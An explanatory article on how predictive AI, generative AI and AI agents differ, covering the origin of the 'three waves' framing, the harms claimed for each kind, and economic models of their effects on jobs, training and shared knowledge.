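# Predictive AI, generative AI and AI agents: how their effects on work and society differ

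## What the three waves are and who divides AI this way

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as recognising a face, writing a letter or booking a flight. Most of the AI that companies and governments have adopted since about 2010 uses machine learning, in which software adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Writers on business and technology often divide the years since then into three waves, each named after its newest kind of system. Predictive AI, which scores and forecasts, came first. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and code, reached the general public with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, spread in 2025 and 2026. The earlier kinds stayed in use when the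 newer ones arrived.

People fear different things from each kind of AI. The usual complaint about predictive AI is that its scores are unfair. Critics say that chatbots take work from beginners and fill the internet with falsehoods, and that agents take over whole tasks and leave nobody accountable. It is less clear whether these differences come from the technology or from how researchers happened to study each kind.

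### Inputs, outputs and who acts

A predictive system takes in a record of a person, machine or event and produces a score, label or forecast. For example, it might use a loan applicant's income and repayment history to estimate the probability of default. The system only produces the estimate. A loan officer then uses the estimate to decide on the loan, or a rule that someone set in advance converts it into an approval or rejection.

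A generative system takes a request, usually in ordinary language, and produces new content. Whoever made the request then decides what to do with the content. In *Generative to Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Schneider (2025) adds that such a system runs on a foundation model, a very large neural network that others can put to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are foundation models for text.

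*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) sets four conditions for an AI agent: it receives a goal rather than a specified task, chooses and operates software tools by itself, keeps track of where it is from one step to the next, and delivers finished work without a human stepping in along the way. An agent's output is a change it makes outside the model, such as a booked seat or an altered file.

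Suppose a customer writes to her phone company to say that it charged her twice in March. A predictive model uses her record (years as a customer, size of her bill, number of past complaints) to estimate a 0.7 probability that she will cancel within three months. The company's retention team calls every customer who scores above 0.6, so it calls her, but the score doesn't affect whether she gets a refund.

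A generative model takes the complaint and an employee's request for a polite reply, and writes three paragraphs of apology and explanation. The employee reads them, corrects the month, sends the letter and arranges the refund herself in the billing system.

An agent starts from an instruction such as "resolve this complaint within the refund policy". It looks up the account, finds two identical charges, checks the policy, refunds one of them through the payment system, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. The employee may see these steps later in a log, or may never see them.

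The three also differ in how easily people can catch a mistake. If the score is too low, the customer gets no call and never learns that a score existed. The employee can catch a bad draft if she is still reading carefully after hundreds of them. If the agent misreads the account, the money is gone before anyone checks.

Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, trace the same progression in responses to computer security incidents. Older systems only flagged anomalies. A generative model can draft a summary or suggest a search of the logs, but a person still runs the commands and applies the fix. An agent can open the ticket, search the logs and start the repair. They argue that the added risk can rise sharply as systems move from prediction to action, but they support this with examples rather than measurements.

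These definitions classify AI by what it produces and who acts on the output, so the same type of model can fit more than one definition. Schneider counts even a simple binary decision among the things a generative model can produce. For example, a company can give a language model CVs and ask for a yes or no on each. Because a recruiter or a rule then acts on the answers, this use counts as predictive AI, even though the model is generative.

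The definition of an agent is even vaguer. Schneider ranks AI by level of autonomy: classical machine learning has none, generative AI assists, and agents occupy three levels, from multi-step work under human oversight to full independence. An agent that stops for approval before every refund would be at the lowest of those three levels, but it would fail the fourth condition in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, which rules out human intervention at intermediate steps. Two studies of "agents" may therefore be about rather different things. Schneider also points out that computer scientists worked with the concept of an agent long before foundation models, and have built agents without them.

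### Where the division comes from

An earlier scheme divided AI into three different waves. In 2017, John Launchbury, an office director at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, described them as handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation.

Handcrafted knowledge meant programs such as TurboTax, for which tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules. Such a program can reason through a case, but it cannot learn and handles the physical world poorly. Launchbury illustrated this with DARPA's desert race for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later, five cars finished the course after teams had turned to machine learning, an example of statistical learning. Contextual adaptation lay mostly in the future. Launchbury hoped for systems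 that could explain that a picture shows a cat because it has ears, paws and fur, and that could learn handwriting from one or two examples instead of 50,000.

This scheme puts predictive and generative systems in the same wave. Launchbury's examples of statistical learning include a program that wrote captions for photographs and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to be offensive within a day. DARPA (2018) used the scheme to announce "AI Next", more than $2 billion of spending on research into the wave that had not yet arrived.

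The present division took shape in 2023 and 2024, largely among people with a commercial interest in AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* in September 2023 that the first wave had been about classification and that the world was now in the generative wave. The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by ‘interactive AI’* reports that he called the third wave an "interactive phase", in which people would ask software to get things done and the software would do them by dealing with other people and other AI systems. He said he had long bet that people would use computers through conversation. He also had a commercial stake in that bet. The interview, which OODA Loop (2023) excerpted, describes him as wanting to use a new billion-dollar company, Inflection, to build a chatbot that does far more than chat.

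A year later Salesforce (2024), which sells software for managing customers, launched a product called Agentforce, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the product itself the third wave of AI. According to VentureBeat, he also foresaw a fourth wave of "droids" and perhaps a "mythical" fifth of human-level general intelligence. The now-common wording came from Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's AI research arm. In an interview with the business writer Bernard Marr (2024), in *The Third Wave Of AI Is Here*, he named predictive, generative and agentic AI in that order and said that agents would automate entire tasks.

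The number of waves has varied from one account to another. In TechRadar's *This is the next revolution*, Benioff goes straight from predictive AI to the agentic "revolution", with no generative wave between them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, listed perception, generation and "physical AI" (robots and driverless cars) in a speech that NVIDIA (2025) published in January. At another event that year, Newsday reported, he put agentic AI third and robotics fourth. Academic accounts also differ. *AI generations* (2025) lists information AI, agentic AI, physical AI and a speculative conscious AI, with no separate generation for generative AI. Abuadbba and colleagues count five phases because they start with hand-written rules and separate older machine learning from deep learning.

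Suleyman, Benioff, Savarese and Huang all had a stake in the wave they announced as the next one. They may still be right, but their accounts predictably favor the newest wave, which is always the one a customer can buy, and make the earlier ones look finished. Savarese did warn that an agent executing the wrong plan in a large company would be a disaster, and in the same interview he described his firm's remedy, which is to keep a human "at the helm".

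Traffic data from OpenRouter are better evidence that something changed than sellers' claims are. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and records the traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with the model calling an outside software tool. By that measure, agentic use made up 0.3% of tokens in January 2025 and between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September of that year. It then rose every month after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and reached 76.8% in September 2026.

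The third wave, if it can be dated, began in the winter of 2025–26, more than a year after Benioff announced it. However, OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's token traffic, and token counts overstate how common agents are because agents use so many tokens. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, agent requests averaged about 48,000 tokens and coding requests about 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for all other requests. Dividing each group's share of tokens by its average suggests that roughly three in four requests were still neither agent work nor coding.

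### Dividing AI by its harms and its logic

Academics who separate these systems are mostly not trying to announce a new era. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want to stop people arguing at cross purposes. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they imagine a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion. ChatGPT and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants differ in how they work, what they are used for, who uses them, and how they fail.

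They think generative AI has made real and rapid progress, though it is unreliable and easy to misuse. Predictive AI, they write, "often does not work at all". They mean in particular forecasts about individual people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job. Their argument is partly that the models lack relevant information. Three defendants may have the same age and number of past offences, yet one is full of remorse, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime. A risk model that uses only age and record must give all three the same score. The other part of the argument concerns accountability. Institutions buy these systems to make decisions cheaply, and the savings come from nobody spending time on the individual case. If that is right, more data will not solve the problem. The argument would not apply to a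 model that forecasts when a pump will fail.

In a conversation with Princeton Engineering about *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan said that generative AI gets the headlines but predictive AI has a far greater impact on people's lives, often without their knowing. A job applicant whom one vendor's model scores poorly may be rejected repeatedly, because many employers use the same vendor. Narayanan made this comparison about two years after ChatGPT's release, before agents had spread, and offered it as a judgement without any measurement. He and Kapoor sell a book but no software, and their argument doesn't involve the newest product on the market.

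Chalmers, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Acceleration of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in their own field, the study of organisations, often treat AI as a single thing, which they call "conceptual flattening". They say that predictive, generative, agentic and embodied systems (embodied meaning robots and other machines with a physical presence) follow different logics and lead to different outcomes. The distinction matters for the questions these researchers ask about expertise, judgement, coordination and authority. For example, a survey might find that "AI adoption" leaves middle managers' authority unchanged only because half the firms bought a forecasting tool, the other half bought a chatbot, and the two had opposite effects that cancelled out. All five authors work at universities, according to the journal's summary of the paper.

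### The effects that writers attribute to each wave

Claims about AI's effects on work and society can be grouped fairly neatly by wave. Here, a task means one of the many activities that make up a job.

| Kind of system | Claimed effects on work | Claimed effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Closer monitoring and rating of workers | Biased decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and bail |
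| Generative AI | Help for novices; fewer entry-level jobs | False or misleading content |
| AI agents | Replacement of whole tasks | Unclear responsibility when something goes wrong |

These divisions may be too neat. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review article, goes further and gives each type a single ethical risk: bias in the training data for traditional AI, infringement for generative AI, unintended actions for single agents, and "uncontrolled goal pursuit" for larger agentic systems. But Schneider lists bias among the problems of generative AI that remain unresolved despite years of effort, so an employer who screens CVs with a language model still faces that risk.

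Some of the sorting probably comes from the research methods. Risk scores are easy to audit because every person gets a number and eventually an outcome, so an auditor can count the errors for men and women, or for black and white defendants, and compare them. An employer can test a chatbot by giving it to half the staff and seeing who works faster. Studying the effects on junior hiring requires payroll records, which economists began to examine once generative AI was widely known. If researchers had spent as long auditing chatbots as they spent auditing risk scores, the table might list "bias" in two or all three of its rows.

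The evidence in the agents' row is also of a different kind. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) covers 2,078 job tasks and draws its risks from a language model, GPT-4o mini, which was asked to imagine up to five for each task. The model worked from a structured framework meant to tie each scenario to something an agent does, and it marked whether the risk arises when the agent replaces the worker or when it assists. This is a sensible way to list possible harms before they occur, but it cannot show how often they occur, and the model may well be repeating the extensive commentary on unaccountable machines in its training data.

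### Objections to the division

The most basic objection to this division is that all three kinds of AI do the same thing. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make this case in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). About a decade ago, they write, lenders were using AI to forecast who would repay, and manufacturers were using it to forecast which machine would break. They argue that chatbots are also prediction engines, though they look quite different, and that managers who forget this will make strategic mistakes. In either case, they say, a firm needs relevant data and human judgement about when and how to use the tool.

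As a description of language models this is close to the mark. A churn model estimates the probability that a customer leaves, given her record. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word (strictly, the next token), given all the words so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

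The software writes by drawing a word from the estimated probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares this to the autoregressive models that economists use to forecast the next value of a series from its earlier values, and warns that the resulting fluency is easy to mistake for agency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes language models as very good statistical models of human language. An agent issues a refund through the same process. Some of the words its model produces form an instruction to another program. Ordinary software carries out that instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

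But the two models predict different things. The churn score predicts a fact about the customer, and in three months the company can check whether it was right. The language model predicts the next word of the apology, but the company cares whether the letter is true and whether it calms the customer down, and the model's probabilities measure neither. Developers have also moved beyond word prediction in training. Schneider describes agents as foundation models combined with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and learns from the feedback. The objection does weaken Kapoor's claim in the Princeton interview that the technologies behind the word "AI" often have nothing to do with each other. That claim is too strong for scores and chatbots, which share a good deal of statistics but are used differently.

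The sociologist Mona Sloane (2026) starts from the same premise as the economists, but she expects prediction to displace human judgement, whereas Agrawal and colleagues expect prediction to need it. In *A dangerous proposition*, an excerpt from her book *Predicted*, she argues that prediction has become a logic for structuring social life. Spam filters, fraud checks, dating and hiring all rely on forecasts, which use data from everybody's past to decide an individual's future. She thinks critics who see mainly surveillance and corporate extraction in AI miss its most powerful effect. Her essay for her publisher, *“Predicted” Author Mona Sloane on AI’s Vision for Society* (2026), extends the claim to every kind of system, from rule-based to generative and agentic. She calls the result the "prediction paradigm", in which institutions come to put the calculation of probabilities above other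 forms of judgement, and people stop thinking of the future as open and worth arguing about.

If she is right, the three waves are minor variations within something larger. Her argument fits the first wave best, because when a court consults a risk score, a forecast takes the place of deliberation about the person. When a system drafts an apology to a customer, it predicts the next word, but it is harder to see what it forecasts about the customer's life. Rule-based programs such as TurboTax, as Launchbury describes them, work through rules and forecast nothing. Her remedy does not depend on the type of system, however. She told the UVA School of Data Science that she wants the public to decide collectively what AI becomes.

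Others object to the word "wave" because the kinds of AI overlap in time. Launchbury argued in 2017 that hand-written rules were still relevant, citing a recent contest in which programs built on such rules had found weaknesses in computer code. Cognitive World's *The Key Differences Between Analytical and Generative AI* quotes a similar 2024 warning that companies new to generative AI may overlook the older "analytical" kind, which most companies still need. The OpenRouter figures show overlap even within the newest traffic. While the agentic share rose to three quarters, non-agentic tokens grew about fifty-fold, from some 2 trillion to 112 trillion a month. In the sample of 2026 requests that were neither agent work nor coding, the largest category was classifying and tagging, which is a first-wave job.

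This overlap matters less for the definitions, which do not depend on dates, than for attempts to infer each kind's effects from when they appeared. A firm that hired fewer juniors in 2026 may have been using scheduling forecasts, chatbots and agents at the same time, so the date does not show which of them, if any, caused the drop. The kinds can also be combined. The phone company's agent could check a customer's churn score before deciding how much to refund, and a customer with a low score would then get less for the same mistake. That refund would be both a biased decision and an automated task, so it belongs in two rows of the table.

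A last group of critics doubts that the type of system matters much compared with the organisation using it. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Organizing Capability Arising from Human-Algorithm Relations*, Stelmaszak Rosa, Joshi and Constantiou argue that AI is a capability that arises only when people and algorithms work together in practice, rather than a thing a firm can install. On this view, the same software may produce different capabilities in two offices.

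Some of the best evidence for this comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who themselves distinguish firmly between types of AI. They describe a tool that forecast how long patients on Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly, would need care. An 85-year-old woman lost her payments after the seventeen days it predicted, though she was in severe pain and could not push a walker. They suggest that such forecasts may have begun as a check on nursing homes, which had a reason to keep patients indefinitely, and become a way of saving money. The insurer Allstate wanted to set prices with a model that disproportionately put older customers on what became known as a "suckers list". Maryland refused to allow it, but the company uses it in at least ten other states. A system for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant, which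 would have given people a reason to neglect their kidneys. Patients and doctors took part in its design, someone noticed the problem, and the designers dropped the forecast. All three tools were predictive AI, but the outcomes depended on an insurer's budget, a state regulator and a consultation.

The type of system still determines which safeguards are available. People can discuss a scoring formula in a consultation before anyone uses it, while a drafting tool needs an employee with time to read what it writes. An agent's safeguards depend largely on its permissions. If the phone company lets its agent refund up to $50 and sends larger refunds to an employee for approval, the same software works as an agent for refunds up to $50 and much more like a drafting tool for larger ones.

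## Economic theory: what each kind of AI should do to the demand for labour

Economists usually study automation task by task. A machine takes over some tasks in a job and changes the value of the rest, and both changes affect how many workers employers want. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach to machine learning several years before ChatGPT. They treat machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using existing data to fill in missing information. A prediction has value only when someone uses it to make a decision, and a decision also takes judgement, or working out how much each possible outcome matters.

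A bank might gain 10 on a loan if the borrower repays and lose 90 if she defaults. If the chance of default is p, the expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, so lending is profitable only when p is below 10%. A machine-learning model can estimate p, but people have to decide how much a repayment is worth and how much a default loses. If the bank's managers decide that a default also damages its reputation and put the loss at 190, the cut-off falls to 5%. The bank then refuses an applicant with a 7% chance of default whom it would have accepted before, although the prediction about her hasn't changed.

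### Four effects of cheaper prediction

Software can directly replace people who predict for a living. Recruiters who screen CVs, for example, predict which applicants will do well. Kira Systems sells software that finds the clauses a merger would affect in a fraction of the time a lawyer or paralegal needs. London taxi drivers used to spend two to four years learning every address in the city and the shortest route between any two. A phone now gives the same route to anyone who can drive, so the taxi drivers' skill is no longer scarce, although they are as skilled as before.

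When the price of prediction falls, a firm may also automate the decision that follows it, if someone can specify in advance what to do for each prediction. The mining company Rio Tinto ran iron-ore trucks in a part of Australia where drivers were unusually expensive, more than 1,000 miles from the nearest major city. It first had people steer the trucks remotely from Perth. In 2016, once software could predict hazards on the road, the company deployed dozens of self-driving trucks. Agrawal and colleagues expected automation to come to mines and warehouses first, because public roads produce many more situations that nobody has planned for.

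In other jobs, a better prediction helps the person who decides. During brain surgery, one device predicts with more than 90% accuracy whether tissue is cancerous, so the surgeon removes less healthy tissue and leaves less of the tumour. Better predictions might help judges even more when they decide on bail. In simulations that Agrawal and colleagues cite, better predictions of who would flee or reoffend could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Those gains depend on judges following the software. Neither case puts many people out of work, since a judge spends little time on prediction.

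Finally, better prediction can create new work by making new decisions worthwhile. This is the effect that would offset the losses. A company that can forecast the path of space debris might sell satellite operators advice on when to move, and investors might then pay for satellites they would otherwise have thought too risky. The three economists admitted that such examples were scarce and speculative in 2019.

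They declined to estimate the net effect on jobs, and radiology shows why. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. The US government's database of occupations lists 29 tasks for a radiologist, and image recognition directly affects only two of them. The others include choosing the examination, explaining the result to another doctor and weighing the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer. If scans became cheaper, doctors might also order more of them. But radiologists may lose the remaining tasks, since a family doctor could advise the patient and a senior technician could supervise the junior ones.

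The same framework already covered software that writes. Agrawal and colleagues count machine translation as prediction of how a person would translate a text, and they report that better translation on eBay raised the volume of trade by 17.5%. They also count Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers three short answers to an email, as prediction. Within weeks of Google making it a default setting in 2018, it was producing 10% of all Gmail replies. Whether Smart Reply replaces or helps a worker depends on who decides what to send. It replaces an executive assistant's work on routine letters, because the assistant drafts them for someone else who makes that decision. Receptionists and loan clerks who decide for themselves what to send can use it to write faster.

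Judgement is only partly a safe skill, because better prediction makes spotting hidden opportunities less valuable and spotting hidden costs more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, using a model in which a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. In the loan example, the bank gains 10 if a borrower repays and loses 90 if not. Lending to everyone therefore loses 40 on average, so a bank without predictions refuses everyone. A loan officer can then add value only by spotting an applicant with a large hidden advantage, such as future business worth another 100 if the loan is repaid, which turns the average loss into a gain of 10. Once software can identify the people who will repay, the bank lends to them anyway, and spotting the advantage no longer changes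 the decision. Spotting a hidden cost now can, as with a borrower who will repay but whose business will embarrass the bank.

People in this model may also leave decisions to software that they would make better themselves. A manager who watches too many kinds of case judges each one worse, so she does best to concentrate on those where judgement matters most and leave the rest to the software. The bank might let the software decide small loans without review for this reason alone.

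The argument for a lasting human role rests on the claim, made in 2018, that no machine could work out how much outcomes matter. The economists' own examples, such as driverless vehicles, weaken this claim. Developers record what human drivers see and do, then train software to predict what a driver would do next. Those recordings reflect the drivers' judgement about how much risk to take for a faster journey. A language model trained on enough human decisions could imitate judgement in the same way, and people would then no longer be needed to supply judgement alongside its predictions.

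### Displaced and reinstated labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer an account that applies to any machine. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and hire more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that people do better than machines raise demand for labour, which is the reinstatement effect. For example, a bank that automates credit checks needs fewer credit analysts, but it may need more branch staff if lending gets cheaper. A new law might also require it to employ people to explain refusals.

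Only the new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and its share of income. The gain from cheaper production depends on how good the machine is. Software that is barely cheaper than a clerk displaces her just as fully as far better software would, but it saves too little to create much work elsewhere. Using data on US industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Their data predate generative AI, but they show that the creation of new tasks can lag behind displacement for a generation, which is a reason not to assume that new jobs will appear as quickly as old ones disappear.

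The number of tasks automated is also a poor guide to wages. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that which tasks are automated matters more. When software removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it removes the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall, even though each worker gets more done. For example, route-finding apps replaced expert work done by London taxi drivers, which opened driving to many more people and cut the drivers' own earnings. Employment in an occupation can therefore grow while its pay falls.

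The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that the tasks in a job usually depend on one another. He draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. If the result is useful only when every task goes right, a machine that does one task perfectly makes it more worthwhile to do the others well, and the worker who does them becomes more valuable. This protects workers when software drafts a letter and leaves the rest to them, but much less when an agent can do every step, because no human task remains to become more valuable.

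### AI as an adviser and AI as a worker

Whether AI can work by itself is the main question in Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Each person in their model has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem is worth one unit. People with less knowledge become workers, who attempt problems and pass on those they cannot solve. People with more knowledge become solvers, who spend all their time helping. Each request uses up a fraction h of a solver's time, even if she turns out not to know the answer. The number of workers n that one solver can serve therefore satisfies

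h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If workers solve 40% of problems alone and the helping cost is 0.5, each worker sends the solver 0.6 requests on average. Answering them takes 30% of her time, so she can serve 1/(0.5 × 0.6), or about 3.3 workers. If she can solve 90% of problems, the team produces 3.3 × 0.9, or about 3 units. The same people working separately would produce about 2.2.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms rent computing power to create identical AI agents with fixed knowledge. They compare AI that can only advise with AI that can also attempt problems by itself, which they call autonomous. The table gives the earnings that follow from their equations when human knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the helping cost is 0.5. These settings and the two levels of AI knowledge come from their own illustrations.

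| AI available | Earnings of a person who knows nothing (z = 0) | Earnings of a person who knows everything (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, also works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Solves 85% of problems, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Solves 85% of problems, also works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |

If the 85% system can only advise, its advice is free, because there is more computing power than advice requires and no other use for it. A person who knows nothing takes every problem to the AI, solves 85% of them and keeps all the proceeds. If the same AI can work alone, each artificial agent could earn 0.85 by itself, so nobody will rent it out as an adviser for less. The person's questions take up half of an agent's time, so she pays 0.425 and keeps 0.425.

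The expert, by contrast, does better with an AI that does the work than with one that only advises. She can supervise about 13 artificial workers, each of which fails on 15% of its problems, and she earns 2 by solving the roughly two failures per period. If the AI only advises, she has no artificial workers to supervise, and many of the people who used to need her get free help from it.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because no computing power sits idle, but workers may not receive the increase. In the example with the 85% system, workers' average earnings are 0.69 without AI, 0.71 with autonomous AI and 0.87 with AI that only advises. Most of the extra output from autonomous AI goes to whoever owns the computers. Ide and Talamàs present the choice as one between output and equality among workers, but in this example workers also earn more on average when AI only advises.

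The effect of autonomous AI on the least knowledgeable people depends on the AI's level of knowledge. The AI is basic if its knowledge matches that of people who would be workers without it, and advanced if it matches that of solvers. In the example, the dividing line is about 0.76. Basic AI takes over routine work, and the best solvers leave their human teams to supervise it. Some former workers move up to replace them. The person who knows nothing then gets help from someone who can solve 53% of problems rather than 76%, so her earnings fall from 0.36 to 0.27. Advanced AI takes over helping workers. Some human solvers return to routine work, and the person at the bottom gains a little because good help is cheaper. In both cases, anyone whose knowledge equals the AI's loses. When the AI can solve 85% of problems, that person's earnings drop from 1.00 to 0.85.

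Whether a system counts as basic or advanced depends on the population. The same system could be basic in a rich country, where it would move people up into problem-solving, and advanced in a poor one, where it would move them down into routine work.

The distinction between the adviser and the autonomous worker only partly matches the one between generative AI and AI agents. A chatbot that answers an employee's questions resembles the adviser, and the phone company's agent that settles a complaint from start to finish resembles the worker, but Ide and Talamàs say that most real systems fall somewhere between. They use the distinction between adviser and worker to explain why assistants in workplace studies helped novices most while advertisements for junior office jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT was a chatbot, and agents had hardly spread by then. If a manager has a chatbot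 draft what a junior used to draft, the junior has lost the task, even though a person reads the result. In the model, the effect depends on which task the AI takes over, and firms can use the same product for different tasks.

### How far the assumptions carry the results

Each comparison in the model holds the AI's knowledge fixed, although the technology is changing. If an autonomous system improved steadily from basic to advanced, the least knowledgeable people would first lose and later gain. Ide and Talamàs find that if AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose too. The 2.00 in the table therefore does not guarantee that experts will gain.

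Ide and Talamàs's model assumes that computing power is abundant compared with human time but scarce compared with the amount of work worth doing. Everyone stays employed because of that scarcity. When Ide and Talamàs instead let computing power exceed the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Full employment in the model is therefore not evidence against mass unemployment, because it follows from the assumption that computing power is scarce.

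The model also assumes that knowledge lies on a single scale, so whoever can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. The radiologist's 29 tasks don't fit this assumption. Software might read an image better than she does but be unable to calm a frightened patient, in which case it makes little sense to call it basic or advanced.

The model assumes that people never learn, even if they spend years passing problems to experts. Of its assumptions, this one has drawn the most new research. Most real experts began as juniors, so AI that takes over junior work could reduce the number of experts later on.

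### Who trains the next experts

Employers have a reason to avoid paying for general training, because a rival can hire the worker once she has learned. The economist Gary Becker described this problem, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains how law firms get round it. They bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. This dull work in effect covers the cost of her training before she can leave. If software reviews the contracts, she can no longer cover that cost this way.

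In *Training in the Age of AI*, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo work out when apprentices can still exchange menial work for training. Their apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later. AI lowers the value of her menial work but may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which raises the value of training. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two". The paper compares the two effects by dividing the output of a fully trained worker by that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if a trained lawyer produces 300 and a novice produces 100, the ratio is 3 and the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice must produce 150 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2 and the career may collapse, unless AI has also made the trained lawyer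 more productive. The result depends on how AI changes expert work, which is hard to measure this early.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that training can deteriorate without any loss of junior jobs. In his model, novices pick up unwritten skills from the expert they work with, and the best experts train the most people. Automation reduces the number of novices each of these experts needs. The others go to weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them, so total output rises at once. But the next generation has learned from worse teachers, and growth slows. A novice would pay to stay with the better expert, but she cannot borrow against her future earnings or accept a wage below zero. Growth can speed up instead if automation saves the best experts so much time that they take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence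 on generative AI fits the slower-growth case better, though he concedes that the data do not yet show where displaced juniors go.

In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model how many juniors firms need in the long run. The number of seniors holds steady when promotions match departures. If a tenth of seniors leave each year, a fifth of juniors leave, and 5% of the juniors who stay learn enough to qualify for promotion, a firm needs 0.1/(0.8 × 0.05), or 2.5 juniors for each senior. This ratio does not depend on productivity. An AI that makes everyone twice as productive may cause a hiring freeze, then a shortage of seniors and a rush to hire juniors, but the ratio eventually returns to 2.5. Those who leave university during the freeze are a "lost cohort". An AI that triples the speed of learning cuts the long-run ratio to about 0.8, so the firm ends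 up with fewer juniors than seniors. A chatbot that teaches novices quickly could therefore shrink the junior workforce permanently. However, the model gives each firm a fixed number of tasks, so it leaves out the possibility that cheaper services would bring in more work.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which juniors learn by doing tasks, and the same technology can either take over existing tasks or help managers create new ones. If learning on the job matters enough, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, people still do most junior tasks, skilled managers keep creating more, and cheaper AI makes people better off. In the other, which the paper calls a "human-capital trap", firms automate junior work, few people become skilled, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. No single employer can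 fix this problem, because each firm is too small to notice its own effect on how much the whole workforce learns.

Ordinary indicators might not reveal the trap, because company profits are about the same in both states and junior workers' wages are higher in the bad one. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend a tax on the profits from automation and a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on new tasks. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage uses that create work. Their equations do not determine which of the two states an economy ends up in. Where learning on the job matters less, only one state is possible, and which one depends on the price of the technology. Firms automate all junior work if the technology is cheap and none if it is expensive.

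These models give routine junior work different roles. In Garicano and Rayo's model it pays for the training, and in Ide's it puts the novice beside an expert. Friebel and colleagues and Afrouzi and colleagues assume that juniors learn by doing the tasks. Workers seem to agree. In a survey described in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, a majority thought that routine junior tasks build the skills for more advanced work. They may be wrong about which tasks do. A young lawyer may learn a great deal from her first hundred contracts and very little from the next thousand, so a firm that automated only the later ones would lose little training. The measured fall in junior hiring can't show which tasks build skills, because it measures the number of jobs rather than what people learn in them.

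### Shared knowledge and agents in markets

Experts who learn by solving problems also add to what other people know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can bear. When she studies the question herself, she learns about both, and a little of what she learns adds to the general knowledge that others share. If AI gives her accurate personal advice, she may stop studying and no longer make that contribution.

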